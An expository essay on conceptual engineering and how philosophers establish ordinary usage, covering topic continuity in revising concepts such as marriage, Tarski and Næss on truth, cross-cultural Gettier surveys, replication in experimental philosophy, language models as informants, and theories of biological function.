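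A replacement concept can also keep the same subject if we can use it to construct the puzzle. Some philosophers hold that the standards for "knowing" something vary with the conversation. Under this concept, each step of the sceptical argument is correct by the standards of some conversation, but no single standard makes them all correct. If that is right, the woman's mistake was to overlook a shift in standards, and the revised concept helps explain why the argument seemed sound.

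Whether a revised account changes the subject also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. The discovery of Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, left astronomers unsure whether they had found a tenth planet. They needed a principled classification, not an explanation of a paradox in the everyday idea of a planet. To show that she has kept to the subject, an author therefore has to state both her definition and the question it is supposed to answer.

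### Topic continuity

The dispute returned with the growth of conceptual engineering, the assessment and deliberate improvement of concepts. In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen generalized Strawson's objection. If a reformer changes what a word applies to, her answers may sound like answers to the original questions when they are answers to new ones. Philosophers now discuss this as the problem of topic continuity, which is whether a revised concept is still about what the old one was about.

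It is sometimes easy to tell whether a revised account changes the subject. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, observe that John Rawls changed his views about justice without changing the topic, whereas people who started to use "justice" to mean shoes would have changed it. A harder case is the proposal in Plato's *Republic* that a just person helps his friends and harms his enemies, which could be a bizarre view about justice or a view about something else.

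The extension of marriage to same-sex couples is a useful test case because so many laws and customs involve the word. Let us assume that "marriage" once applied only to unions between a man and a woman. Someone could reply that the word had always covered same-sex couples, though most speakers didn't realise it. In that case people didn't revise the concept but only corrected a mistake about what it applied to, like a jeweller who finds that a "gold" ring is brass. Haslanger (2019) also mentions this possibility in *How Not to Change the Subject*. She uses marriage to show how a concept could change, but doesn't insist that this one did.

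### Same topic, different meaning

Cappelen answers that sameness of topic is looser than sameness of meaning, so two people can talk about the same topic even though their words have different extensions. He tests for this by looking at how people report one another's words. If we can naturally use the revised word to report what earlier speakers said, the topic has not changed.

Marriage seems to pass the test. A woman with a wife can say, "My grandmother believed that marriage is for life, and so do I." It would be odd to reply that her grandmother had been talking about something else. The test also fits the political debate over same-sex marriage. When one person said that two men could marry and another said they couldn't, they seemed to disagree about marriage. If a shared topic required a shared extension, they might merely have been talking past each other, which is hard to believe.

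However, a report can sound natural just because the word is the same. A journalist could write that the White House and AI developers both have plans for superintelligence, and few readers would notice that the White House's term now covers film recommenders. People who oppose a revision may also refuse to make the report. An opponent of same-sex marriage might say that two women "call themselves married" but not that they are. The test then gives a clear result only after most people have accepted the new usage, and its defenders no longer need the test by that point.

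A revised account can also leave out what people cared about even though they still naturally describe it as being about the same subject. Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is, roughly, what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of her would want her actual self to want. McPherson and Plunkett imagine a case in which people still compare Railton's views about goodness with Kant's, but no longer use the revised word to guide decisions as they now use "good". Anyone who had used the word to decide how to live could reasonably say that Railton had changed the topic.

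### Same function

In *The Revisionist's Rubric*, Prinzing (2018) argues that whether a revision changes the subject depends on the concept's function. As long as a concept can still perform its function, it remains the same concept, and its users are still talking about the same subject.

Haslanger holds a similar view but thinks a concept has a function only relative to some system. In her example, bees are pollinators in the system that produces corn and producers in the system that produces honey. Marriage in the West has regulated sexual intimacy, provided for the care of children and created economic units. Same-sex couples were living together in ways that served some of these functions before the law recognised them. On her view, "marriage" can still express the same concept when it includes them, because it gives the new set of couples the place in the social system that the old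 set had.

Haslanger supports this with the history of the metre. People have defined its length in at least six ways since 1798, and some of these changes altered it very slightly. They wanted a stable and convenient unit throughout, so we don't have to conclude that they kept replacing one concept with another. Haslanger admits that this is an easy case because, unlike marriage, the metre was deliberately created for a known purpose.

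Cappelen objects that ordinary concepts have no function beyond the obvious one. We use "salmon" to talk about salmon and "freedom" to talk about freedom, and what else we do with the words varies without limit. Amie Thomasson replies that not every use of a thing gives it a function. Opening a paint can with a screwdriver does not make the screwdriver a can opener. She suggests asking what a concept enables people to do that they could not do as well without it.

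This is a fair reply, but the function test has a more serious difficulty because somebody has to choose the system in which the function is identified. Haslanger cites research by Claudia Goldin on white working women in the United States between 1870 and the early 1920s. Most of them were unmarried and expected to leave their jobs when they married, so they had little opportunity or reason to acquire skills that would bring higher wages. Relative to the system of employment, then, one function of marriage was to keep women and men in separate jobs. A reformer would be glad to end that separation and would not think she had ended marriage by doing so. A church, however, might hold that the function of marriage in its own practice is to unite a man and a woman. Each side can choose a function that supports its own verdict, and the test provides no way to choose between them.

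### Does continuity matter?

A reformer could also admit that she is changing the subject and deny that this is a fault. Belleri (2021) distinguishes "semantically conservative" inquiry, in which words must keep their meanings, from "semantically progressive" inquiry, in which their meanings may change. On this view, we should ask what an inquiry is for and whether the new concept serves that purpose better.

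A historian who wants to know what marriage meant to a Victorian couple has to keep the Victorian meaning, but a campaigner can concede that "marriage" used to mean the union of a man and a woman and argue that the law should now use the word for something fairer. Breaking with the old meaning can even be the aim. If contempt is part of a slur's meaning, as some philosophers think, then people who reclaim the slur want to remove that part.

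But other people need a reason to adopt the new concept. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, argues that greater precision or consistency does not generally give them one, unless they already aim at such things. A registrar has no reason to marry two women just because a philosopher's definition of marriage is more exact. Fairness would be a much better reason. But to show that excluding same-sex couples was unfair, the campaigner has to say what marriage gave the people who had it, such as legal rights and public recognition. So even if she doesn't care about keeping the topic, she has to explain why the old concept mattered.

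McPherson and Plunkett think philosophers have been asking about several kinds of continuity at once. A revision may preserve, to varying degrees, smooth communication, what the word represents, or the inferences people draw with it. They propose that how much each kind counts should depend on the interests of the people in the conversation. Their proposal explains why Railton's definition could keep the topic in one conversation and change it in another. It helps less with marriage, because the campaigner and her opponent are in the same conversation and disagree about which kind of continuity is important.

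### Coining a new word

A philosopher can avoid much of this trouble by coining a new word and leaving the old one unchanged, as Carnap did when he wrote "Piscis" instead of "fish". Readers can't mistake the new concept for the old one, and they can keep asking their original questions in the original words.

In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), David Chalmers proposed settling some disputes by having the parties stop using the contested word and see whether they still disagree about anything relevant. For example, the two neighbours who differ over whether a man in a twenty-year partnership is a bachelor may find that they agree about everything else, including that he has never had a wedding and has been settled for two decades. In that case, their dispute was only about the word. If they want to go on discussing both ideas, they can call them "bachelor₁" and "bachelor₂".

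The dispute about marriage would not end if both sides stopped using the word. They could still disagree about whether two women should be able to adopt a child together or inherit from each other as a husband and wife do. Even if they agreed on all the legal rights, they might disagree about whether same-sex and opposite-sex couples deserve the same public standing. Using the same name for both is one way of recognising that standing, so a dispute over who gets the word can matter a good deal.

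For this reason, a new word can have drawbacks. The United Kingdom introduced civil partnerships for same-sex couples in 2005, with nearly all the legal rights of marriage, but many couples still wanted to be able to marry. Haslanger thinks that if people had recognised only "life partnerships" between same-sex partners, the struggle for equal rights and respect would probably have taken longer at best. Civil partnerships are also a problem for the function test, because they served most of the same functions as marriage, yet people on both sides thought it mattered that they were not marriages.

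Some of the disadvantages of introducing a new term are legal. Suppose a pension scheme promises payments to an employee's widow or widower. If the law extends marriage to same-sex couples, the promise normally covers their surviving spouses too. If the law instead creates a new status with a new name, someone has to amend the scheme or pass a general rule that treats the new status like marriage. People would also have to work out what one "life partner" owes another who is ill, whereas they already know roughly what a husband owes his wife.

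People also rely on a word to decide which research findings apply. If studies found that married patients recover faster from surgery, a doctor might expect the same of a man who has a husband. She could be wrong, because the older studies included no such couples. If there were a different word for his relationship, she would have to ask whether the finding applied to him. Keeping an old word saves people the trouble of establishing everything again, but it also encourages them to draw conclusions that nobody has checked. It makes most sense when the laws, duties and findings attached to the word ought to carry over to the new cases. When they ought not to, or when nobody knows, a new word is safer. Authors who propose new words for AI agents face the same choice.

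### Adapting concepts to new technology

Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, point out that a concept can serve people well until new technology changes their circumstances. They call the response "conceptual adaptation", because its main aim is to keep our concepts working rather than to make them better than before. Reformers, by contrast, usually assume that something was wrong with the old concept.

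Their historical example is the mechanical ventilator. By the 1960s, doctors could keep some patients with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely, even though they showed no significant brain activity. Nobody was sure whether these patients were alive or dead, so it was also unclear whether surgeons could take their organs for transplants, and whether a doctor who removed the ventilator would be killing them or letting them die. Doctors responded by introducing the concept of brain death and rules for treating such patients. This was an improvement on the confusion that ventilators had caused, but not on the situation before ventilators, when nobody needed the concept.

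The name "brain death" was a compromise between keeping an old word and coining a new one. Because it contained the word "death", doctors who accepted it could apply existing rules about the dead. With a wholly new word, they would still have had to ask whether the patient was dead.

Hopster and Löhr call this kind of case a conceptual gap, meaning that people lack a concept for something new. They also discuss overlaps, in which competing concepts seem to fit. If a robot behaves exactly like a loving partner, people who think love is a matter of behaviour may say it loves its owner, while people who think love requires real emotions and intentions will disagree. The charge of changing the subject has little force in either kind of case, because established usage was not clear enough for a revision to contradict it.

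Hopster and Löhr add a third category, misalignment, in which a concept fails to serve the aims of its users. Their example is a dispute about agency. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A group of AI ethicists replied that the letter misattributed agency to such systems and that their builders should be accountable. Hopster and Löhr treat this as a case for preserving a human-centred concept of agency, so that developers cannot shift responsibility onto their products.

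This is less clearly adaptation. The ethicists thought the letter misapplied an existing concept, and they did not say the concept needed to change. If the reason for preserving the concept is to hold developers responsible, that is the kind of moral aim that usually motivates reformers. Hopster and Löhr accept that adapting a concept and improving it can overlap.

### Changing usage from within

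People often adapt their concepts without help from philosophers, as when they began to call electronic messages "mail". *Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026), an article in the journal *Inquiry*, argues that deliberate revision is more like this than the engineering metaphor suggests. Nobody can take a concept out of use, repair it and put it back, as an engineer can with a machine part, because a concept exists only as long as people keep using it, teaching it, arguing about it and correcting one another. On this view, a philosopher who proposes a revision is taking part in usage along with everyone else, not redesigning it from outside.

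Marriage fits this description well. Same-sex couples treated each other as spouses before the law did, and their families and employers had to decide whether to do the same. Haslanger herself says that proposals in philosophy journals do not change what ordinary words mean, and she thinks philosophers can contribute by working with social movements. The astronomers' vote on the word "planet" worked because people were already inclined to follow these specialists' usage, although the vote looks more like engineering than the marriage case does.

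Deliberate revision is still possible. Campaigners could criticise the old concept of marriage without a standpoint outside all usage, by appealing to what people already meant by "fair" and "family". Similarly, a philosopher who wants people to use "agent" differently has to persuade them with concepts they already accept.

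## How can anyone find out what the established usage is?

Anyone who says that an account agrees with usage, or departs from it for a good reason, is making a claim about how people speak and reason. Philosophers have mostly supported such claims by asking themselves what they would say. They can also ask other people to define the word, ask them whether it applies in particular cases, or look at what people have written unprompted. These methods can give different answers for the same word, as Alfred Tarski noticed with "true".

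### Tarski's condition

Tarski wanted a definition of "true" that captured what people already meant by it. In Tarski (1944), *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, he starts from Aristotle's remark that to say of what is that it is, is true. He thought that later formulas such as "truth is agreement with reality" were too imprecise to test a definition against, so he looked for something sharper and settled on sentences like this one:

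"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side is about an English sentence and the right side is about snow. The general pattern is "X is true if and only if p", where a sentence replaces "p" and a name of that sentence replaces "X". Tarski called a definition of truth materially adequate if every sentence of this pattern follows from it.

The condition is easy to apply. Suppose someone defines a true sentence as one that most people believe. Her definition implies that "the Earth goes round the Sun" is true if and only if most people believe that it does. It doesn't imply that the sentence is true if and only if the Earth goes round the Sun, so the definition fails the condition.

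However, no definition can meet the condition for the whole of English. Let S be the sentence "S is not true". The pattern then requires that S is true if and only if S is not true, which is a contradiction. Tarski avoided this by defining truth only for languages that cannot describe their own sentences as true, and stating the definition in a second, richer language. He thought the problem could be solved only approximately for everyday language, by working with an exact language that differs from it as little as possible. If he was right, perfect faithfulness to the everyday use of "true" would lead to the same contradiction.

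Some critics doubted that Tarski's definition of truth matched everyday usage even approximately. Tarski replied that the everyday meaning is somewhat vague, so any exact definition will deviate from it a little. He believed that his definition largely agreed with everyday usage, but admitted that he might be wrong and said that questionnaires could settle the matter. In one group he had heard about, only 15 per cent agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90 per cent agreed that the sentence "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing.

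This did not surprise Tarski. An intelligent adult with no training in philosophy may not understand the question of whether truth is agreement with reality, and then her answer is worthless. But she will understand the question of whether "it is snowing" could be true when it isn't snowing. Tarski concluded that most of these people seemed to reject a view when it was stated in philosophers' language and accept it when it was stated in plain words, though he wasn't sure it was fair to call it the same view.

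People can therefore use a word competently with a poor theory of it, or none. An account they would reject on hearing it may still describe their usage correctly. The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence for Tarski's own definition, because people who think truth is agreement with reality would also accept the sentence about snow.

### Næss's interviews

Tarski's figures probably came from the work of Arne Næss, a young Norwegian who had attended the seminars of the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers. According to Murphy (2014), in *Experimental Philosophy*, Næss was puzzled that people so proud of their scientific attitude relied on intuition to say how others use words. In his 1938 *"Truth" as Conceived by Those Who Are Not Professional Philosophers*, Næss asked how philosophers knew what the man in the street thought about truth. He wrote that some might have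 asked their wives or assistants, but he saw little sign of it.

Næss and his assistants interviewed 300 people, none of them a professional philosopher. They asked for examples of true things and a definition of "true", and above all they asked what all true things have in common. The interviewers were themselves novices on the subject, which made them less likely to steer the conversation.

Ulatowski reproduces two of the interviews in *Ordinary Truth in Tarski and Næss*. A 22-year-old medical student kept falling silent, and at one point asked whether it mattered who was telling the truth. A 36-year-old barrister said that truth was an agreement between something he had thought and the results of observation. He then wondered how anybody could establish such an agreement, and said that one could write a thousand pages on the subject before making a real start.

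Ninety-four per cent of the subjects thought that true things had something in common, but they disagreed about what it was. Only 7 per cent accepted "agreement with reality" and 5 per cent "agreement with fact". Others mentioned what one can prove, what one learns through the senses, what serves life, or what everyone agrees on. Næss found practically every theory that philosophers had defended, and no majority for any of them, so he called it nonsensical to speak of *the* common-sense view of truth. Murphy says Næss identified about thirty-seven theories. Næss later described about thirteen interesting differences in how people use "true" and "false", so the total depends a good deal on how one sorts the answers.

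Tarski's worry that people might not understand such questions applies to these interviews too. Næss addressed this doubt in his 1938 monograph by pointing out that, with few exceptions, subjects aged 13 or over gave answers very like the formulas in philosophy books. He asked anyone who still doubted that the subjects understood the question to explain how we know that philosophers understand it.

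Næss also showed people a rough version of Tarski's pattern, "'p' is true if p", and asked what they thought of it as a definition. Opinions were divided, with one person complaining that it only amounted to "truth is truth" and another that it was circular. This is compatible with the 90 per cent figure, because someone can accept every sentence of the pattern and still find the pattern useless as an explanation of truth.

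### One concept or many?

Næss inferred that people do not all mean the same thing by "true". Ulatowski agrees that the interviews reveal no single ordinary concept of truth that a philosopher could check a definition against.

Asay, in *Arne Næss's Experiments in Truth*, objects that this confuses a concept with a conception, meaning a person's beliefs or theory about something. Two people with different theories of truth can share the concept of truth, and they must share it to disagree about truth at all. Otherwise the philosophers who have argued about truth for the past century were never arguing with one another. Asay also suspects that some of Næss's subjects had no theory of truth until an interviewer asked for one. Næss himself said he had never heard a non-philosopher define truth unprompted.

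Asay is right that different theories do not establish different concepts, but his argument doesn't establish a shared concept either. People sometimes talk past one another, as the neighbours may when they disagree about who is a bachelor. Looking at how people apply the word would help to decide. If two people call the same sentences true whenever they agree about the facts, there is little reason to think they have different concepts, however different their theories sound. The interviews contain little evidence of this kind, though the question about snow provides some.

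### When do two sentences say the same thing?

In 1953 Næss tried a method that did not depend on people's theories. He gave 129 students at the University of Oslo sets of sentences and asked which sentences in each set expressed the same assertion. One set contained a sentence saying that the University Library has at least one Bible, and two others that added "it is true that" or "it is perfectly certain that" to the front of it.

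Two sentences counted as the same assertion for a student if she could imagine no circumstances in which she would accept one as warranted and reject the other. These are some of the results, as percentages of the students who answered:

| Subject of the sentences | Plain sentence same as "true" | Plain sentence same as "perfectly certain" | "True" same as "perfectly certain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library has a Bible | 87 | 84 | 91 |
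| The library has no Bible | 75 | 7 | 7 |
| Darwin's theory of selection | 44 | 41 | 87 |

Hardly anyone treated "not true" and "not perfectly certain" as equivalent (second row), so these students did not take "true" to mean "perfectly certain", though the first row alone might suggest it. Asay thinks the instructions, by mentioning warrant, led the students to consider when they would be entitled to say each sentence. They apparently thought that one should assert something only if one is perfectly certain of it. A student entitled to say that the library has a Bible is then also entitled to say that this is perfectly certain. But a student who has never looked is entitled to say that it isn't perfectly certain that the library has a Bible, and not entitled to say that it has none. Næss had set out to study sameness of meaning but, if Asay is right, mostly measured the students' standards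 for making assertions.

Barnard and Ulatowski were more interested in the third row, where the figure falls to 44 per cent. They took the fall as a sign that people think about truth differently depending on the subject, which would support pluralism, the view that truth is not the same thing in every area. Asay blames the questionnaire. It told the students to imagine a statement of Darwin's theory, without giving them one, and to compare it with "Darwin's selection theory is true". Some of them may have imagined a description of the theory rather than an assertion of it. Næss himself called the wording unfortunate. The figure was 85 per cent for a set about the wave theory of light, which used "it is true that", as the sentences about the Bible did.

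Barnard and Ulatowski repeated the study with more consistent wording. This time the proportion fell from 94 per cent for the Bible to 81 per cent for Darwin, a much smaller drop than Næss's, so the original wording probably produced most of the effect. The remaining difference was statistically significant, and it might reflect something about evolution, such as people's reluctance to call a controversial theory simply true.

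According to Asay, none of this counts for or against Tarski, who required only that the two sides of his equivalences be true or false together. The two sides can meet this requirement without meaning the same thing, since "snow is white" is about snow and "'snow is white' is true" is about a sentence.

### The method of cases

Most philosophers describe a situation and consider whether the word applies to it, rather than asking for definitions or about sameness of meaning. The best-known example is a 1963 paper in which Edmund Gettier attacked the view that knowledge is justified true belief. On that view, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she has good reason to believe it.

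Here is a story of the kind Gettier used. Paul's wife, Mary Jones, has not come home from work. He rings the local hospitals, and one of them confirms that a Mary Jones has arrived there after a car crash. This patient is another woman with the same name. But Paul's wife has in fact had a heart attack, and doctors are treating her at a different hospital a few miles away. Does Paul know that his wife is in hospital? The argument against the traditional view goes as follows:

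1. If knowledge is justified true belief, then anyone with a justified true belief has knowledge.
2. Paul has a justified true belief that his wife is in hospital.
3. Paul does not know that his wife is in hospital.

Therefore, knowledge is not justified true belief.

The traditional view counts too many cases as knowledge, and one invented story is enough to refute it because it was meant to hold in every possible case. Philosophers have proposed dozens of extra conditions to exclude people like Paul, but none is widely accepted. Some have concluded that nobody can analyse knowledge into simpler parts.

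The method is good at separating things that normally occur together. People with well-founded true beliefs are rarely right by luck, so they seldom have to decide in ordinary conversation whether luck matters to knowledge, but a story can make them decide. The third premise, however, rests only on how the case strikes the person considering it. She can tell what she would say about Paul, but that doesn't establish whether other speakers would say the same.

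### Gettier cases in four languages

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich put such cases to students in the United States. Most of those with a Western background agreed with the philosophers, but majorities of those with an East Asian or South Asian background said the person in the story had knowledge. If this was typical, philosophers had mistaken the usage of their own culture for everyone's. But each of the two Asian groups had only 23 members, and all the students read the stories in English.

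Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, tested the question in people's own languages. Their 521 participants, from the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, read the story about Paul, a second Gettier case and two stories for comparison. In one comparison story, a man looks at a red table in a furniture shop and plainly knows that it is red. In the other, a woman admires a fake diamond, falsely believing that it is real.

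After each story, the researchers asked how justified the belief was, because someone who thinks Paul was foolish to trust the hospital can deny that he knows without contradicting the traditional view. They excluded people who didn't think the beliefs were justified, misunderstood the stories or didn't finish the questionnaire. This left 245 people, of whom 104 were Japanese, 64 American, 40 Indian and 37 Brazilian.

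The researchers first asked whether the person knew. They then asked participants to choose between saying that he knew and saying that he felt as if he knew but didn't actually know. In reply to the second question, between 65 and 95 per cent of participants denied knowledge in the Gettier cases, depending on the country and the story. The four countries did not differ significantly.

In India, where the questionnaire was in Bengali, only about a third of participants denied that Paul knew when asked the simple question, whereas most Americans, Brazilians and Japanese denied it. Machery and colleagues suggest that *jáná*, the usual Bengali translation of "know", doesn't always distinguish knowing from believing. If so, the second question would have made the distinction clear.

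The suggestion is plausible, but a critic could say that the second question suggests the distinction to people. The comparison stories partly answer this objection, because in all four countries people were much less willing to attribute knowledge in the Gettier cases than in the case of the red table, on both questions. So the Indian participants saw a difference between the stories even when nobody had suggested one.

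The result indicates only that the words for "know" in these four languages can express something more demanding than justified true belief. Machery and colleagues point out that the words may still express four different concepts, each adding something different to justified true belief. The result is also limited because most of the participants were students.

Later studies have supported the main finding. Machery et al. (2017) extended the survey to 24 sites and 17 languages and again found that people widely shared the philosophers' verdict. When 4,724 people in 19 regions read three further stories, they were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases of justified true belief than in Gettier cases. The difference is clear, but a good many people still thought that the person in a Gettier case did know.

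People also attribute knowledge less often in Gettier cases where the evidence only appears to bear on the fact in question, as with the hospital's report about the wrong Mary Jones, than in those where it really does. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey tested this effect in three experiments in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, and some of their results differed between Americans and Indians. A philosopher who generalises from one Gettier case may therefore misjudge how people respond to others.

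Even when groups really do give different answers, they may not differ in usage. Ernest Sosa observed that readers fill in details a story leaves out, and that people from different backgrounds may fill in different ones. Two people who disagree about Paul may therefore be imagining different situations. The story about the red table describes the shop's lighting as clear and natural, presumably so that nobody would wonder about coloured lamps, but no author can specify every detail.

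### Would another survey give the same answer?

A survey is weak evidence of established usage if a second team repeats it and gets a different result. In *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues repeated 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. For nearly every year, they chose the most cited paper and two others at random. Twenty research teams in eight countries ran the replications. The median number of participants was 85 in the original studies and 183 in the replications.

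There is no single test of whether a replication has succeeded, so Cova and colleagues used three:

- The teams themselves judged that 31 of the 40 results had held up, or 77.5 per cent.
- Of the 37 studies that had originally reported a statistically significant effect, 29 showed a significant effect in the same direction again, or 78.4 per cent.
- On a stricter test, which also required that the effect not be clearly smaller than before, 24 of the 34 studies that they could compare succeeded, or 70.6 per cent.

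Earlier replications in psychology might have led one to expect about 35 per cent of the results to hold up. The teams judged that 64 per cent of the most cited results held up, compared with 85 per cent of those chosen at random. The best-known findings about ordinary concepts therefore warrant somewhat less trust than the overall figure suggests.

The size of an effect can matter as much as whether it exists. In one well-known study, 23 per cent of people held someone responsible for an action in a world where everything is determined, but 64 per cent did so when the action was emotionally disturbing. A later analysis of several replications confirmed that emotion made a difference, but found that emotion accounted for only 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Only the first result suggests that emotion changes what most people would say.

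Of the 40 studies, only five were about knowledge and one about language, so the project is at best indirect evidence about surveys of usage. Replication also cannot correct a bad question. If Næss had put his question about Darwin to ten more groups of students, he might well have got the same misleading result each time.

### Counting words

Linguists often study usage by searching a corpus, a large body of recorded speech or writing, rather than by questioning people. Næss also did some early work of this kind. In a 1933 study, he counted scientists' uses of "show", "prove" and "demonstrate".

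One of the 40 replicated studies, by the philosopher Kevin Reuter, used web search results as its data. Many philosophers hold that a pain and the feeling of pain are the same thing, so nobody can have a pain without feeling it. Reuter compared how often people wrote that they "feel" a pain and that they "have" one, and found that they tended to use "feel" for milder pains and "have" for more severe ones. He argued that this makes sense if people distinguish the pain from the feeling. A mild sensation leaves some doubt about whether anything is wrong, so people report only the feeling, just as they say that something "looks" red rather than "is" red when they have caught only a faint glimpse of it.

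Nobody prompted these writers, so Reuter's wording could not have influenced them. But his interpretation is still an inference from the pattern, which could have another explanation. Perhaps people say "I have a severe pain" mainly to doctors, and they seldom see a doctor about mild pains.

Counting uses also requires a lot of sorting. A search for "know" finds "you know" as a filler, "I don't know" as a polite way to disagree, and "do you know Anna?" alongside the uses that interest most philosophers. Nat Hansen, J. D. Porter and Kathryn Francis used corpora to check philosophers' claims about how often people use "know" in various ways. They argue that such work reveals facts about the word that philosophers would have overlooked by relying on reflection alone.

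Corpora are less helpful for finding out what a word excludes. People rarely write about anyone in Paul's situation, and the absence of a sentence from a corpus does not mean that speakers would reject it. The sentences that do occur also need interpreting. A novelist who writes "She knew he would come back, but he never did" may only be describing how things seemed to the woman, so the sentence does not establish that one can know a falsehood. Machery and colleagues offered "feels like he knows" as a separate answer partly because "know" can be used in this way.

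### Language models as informants

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so researchers might be able to ask a model about usage instead of searching a corpus or paying survey participants. They have tried this in two ways.

One way is to have a model apply a definition to a long list of cases. Bradley Allen did this with the astronomers' definition of a planet and Haslanger's proposed definition of a woman, taking his cases from Wikidata, a public database. The model classified many of them well, and its explanations helped identify problems in the definitions and the data. This is a quick way to find cases where an account has surprising implications, but somebody still has to establish what people say about those cases.

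The other way is to use the model's answers in place of people's. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. But when Peter Park and colleagues used a model from the same family to repeat 14 psychological studies, they could not analyse six of them because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. The model reproduced the original results of three of the other eight.

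These models are several generations old, so the figures don't show how well current ones match people. But they illustrate why an average is not enough. If half the neighbours call the man in the twenty-year partnership a bachelor and half refuse to, usage is divided, and a model that always gives one answer won't reveal this. A researcher would have to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread among real speakers.

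Gettier cases raise another problem, because a model's training text probably includes a great deal of philosophy that treats Gettier's verdict as obvious. If the model's answer is that Paul doesn't know, that answer may reflect what philosophers write about knowledge, which is no evidence of what anyone else would say. New stories with unfamiliar details would reduce this risk, though a capable model may well recognise the Gettier structure.

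### Are experts better judges than survey participants?

Many philosophers thought that Næss was wasting his time. Ernest Nagel, reviewing the 1938 book, predicted that Næss would remain an outcast among philosophers and have to console himself with being a mere scientist. Such reactions reflect a serious objection. A survey participant who spends a minute on a story may misread it, confuse what is true with what is certain, or answer as if asked what it would be polite to say. A philosopher has practice in avoiding such mistakes. The objection concludes that we should not poll the public to find out what the established usage is, just as we do not poll it to settle questions in arithmetic.

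Part of the reply is that a mathematician can usually check her intuition with a proof, whereas a philosopher who judges that Paul doesn't know has little to check the judgement against except other people's judgements. Training also doesn't seem to remove every source of error. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other people.

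Philosophical training may also change the usage that it is supposed to reveal. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman found that philosophers' verdicts on Gettier cases differ strikingly from those of academics in other fields. We can't tell from the philosophers' confidence whether they see more clearly what everyone means by "know" or have learned to mean something slightly different by it.

Næss thought intuition an excellent guide wherever different people's intuitions agreed, as they do in parts of mathematics, but he complained that philosophers had not reached such agreement about usage. The Gettier verdict does fairly well by this standard. Most philosophers accepted it as soon as they read the paper, and the later surveys largely supported them, whereas claims about what ordinary people take truth to be did much worse.

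Experts are most useful in preparing the questions. It took a philosopher to notice that the sentences about Darwin differed in form from the sentences about the Bible, and asking more students would not have revealed it. But once the question is clear, a philosopher who wants to know what most speakers would say has no good reason to consult only her colleagues.

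## Whose usage counts when groups of speakers disagree?

Asking most speakers is the right way to establish usage only if theirs is the usage that matters. A botanist counts a green bean as a fruit because it carries the plant's seeds, while a shopper counts it as a vegetable. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, treat each classification as valid for its own purpose, since botanists want to explain how plants reproduce and shoppers want something to eat. An author writing about fruit just has to say which group's usage she is following.

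Deciding whose usage counts is harder when two groups think they are discussing the same thing, or when one has borrowed its concept from the other. Everyday speakers, scientists and philosophers have disagreed in these ways about what a function is, which traits are innate and what counts as a planet.

### The function of the heart

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander have defended much the same definition of biological function, in which an organ's function depends on its history. Roughly, the function of a heart is whatever earlier hearts did that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and that therefore helps explain why there are hearts today. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors, so only pumping is the heart's function.

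The definition deals well with things that don't work. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, which is why we say something is wrong with it. Robert Cummins had explained functions by what a part can do within a larger system. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that a broken can opener is still for opening cans. She adds that on Cummins's view clouds arguably have the function of making rain, because they do this in the water cycle, but they have no function in the sense that implies a purpose.

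Larry Wright, Ernest Nagel and others objected to historical definitions like this by pointing to William Harvey, who announced in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body. Harvey was right about the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published the theory of natural selection. He can't have been referring to natural selection, so it seems that the word "function" doesn't refer to it either.

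Millikan replies that this objection works only against someone reporting what people have in mind when they use the word. She has no such aim, and regards the search for necessary and sufficient conditions in people's concepts as hopeless. Her definition is theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water as H2O. A Londoner who asked for water in 1628 was asking for H2O without knowing it. Similarly, Harvey could speak correctly about the heart's function without knowing what functions are.

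Invented counterexamples do not trouble her either. If scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of you, its heart would have no ancestors, so on Millikan's definition it would have no function. Many people find it obvious that the double's heart would be for pumping blood. Millikan compares them to someone who takes fool's gold for gold, because the heart has all the marks by which we normally recognise a function but lacks the history that makes something a function.

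The comparison is a little strained, because a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by examining it, but no surgeon could find any difference between your heart and your double's. If the double had a heart attack, the surgeon would have every reason to say that its heart was failing. Millikan has to deny that it could fail, because on her account it isn't supposed to do anything. She can fairly answer that nobody will ever meet such a creature. An odd verdict about it may be acceptable if the definition fits the hearts we actually have, including the diseased ones.

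Usage still matters more to Millikan than her talk of theoretical definitions might suggest. She claims that her definition covers all the actual cases in which people ascribe functions, from kidneys to screwdrivers. She also admits that this could have turned out otherwise, as it did with jade, which proved to be two chemically different minerals. If half the things people credit with functions had lacked the right kind of history, her definition would have been in serious trouble. Enough real cases could therefore refute her, though a speaker's ignorance of Darwin or an imaginary double could not.

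Unlike Millikan, who refuses to analyse concepts, Neander analyses the concept of function held by present-day biologists. "Functions as Selected Effects" (1991) argues that biologists implicitly understand a trait's function to be the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In her view, this understanding is what matters, so Harvey's usage is irrelevant. The meanings of scientific words change with theories, and what a seventeenth-century physician meant by "function" is poor evidence of what a biologist means by it now.

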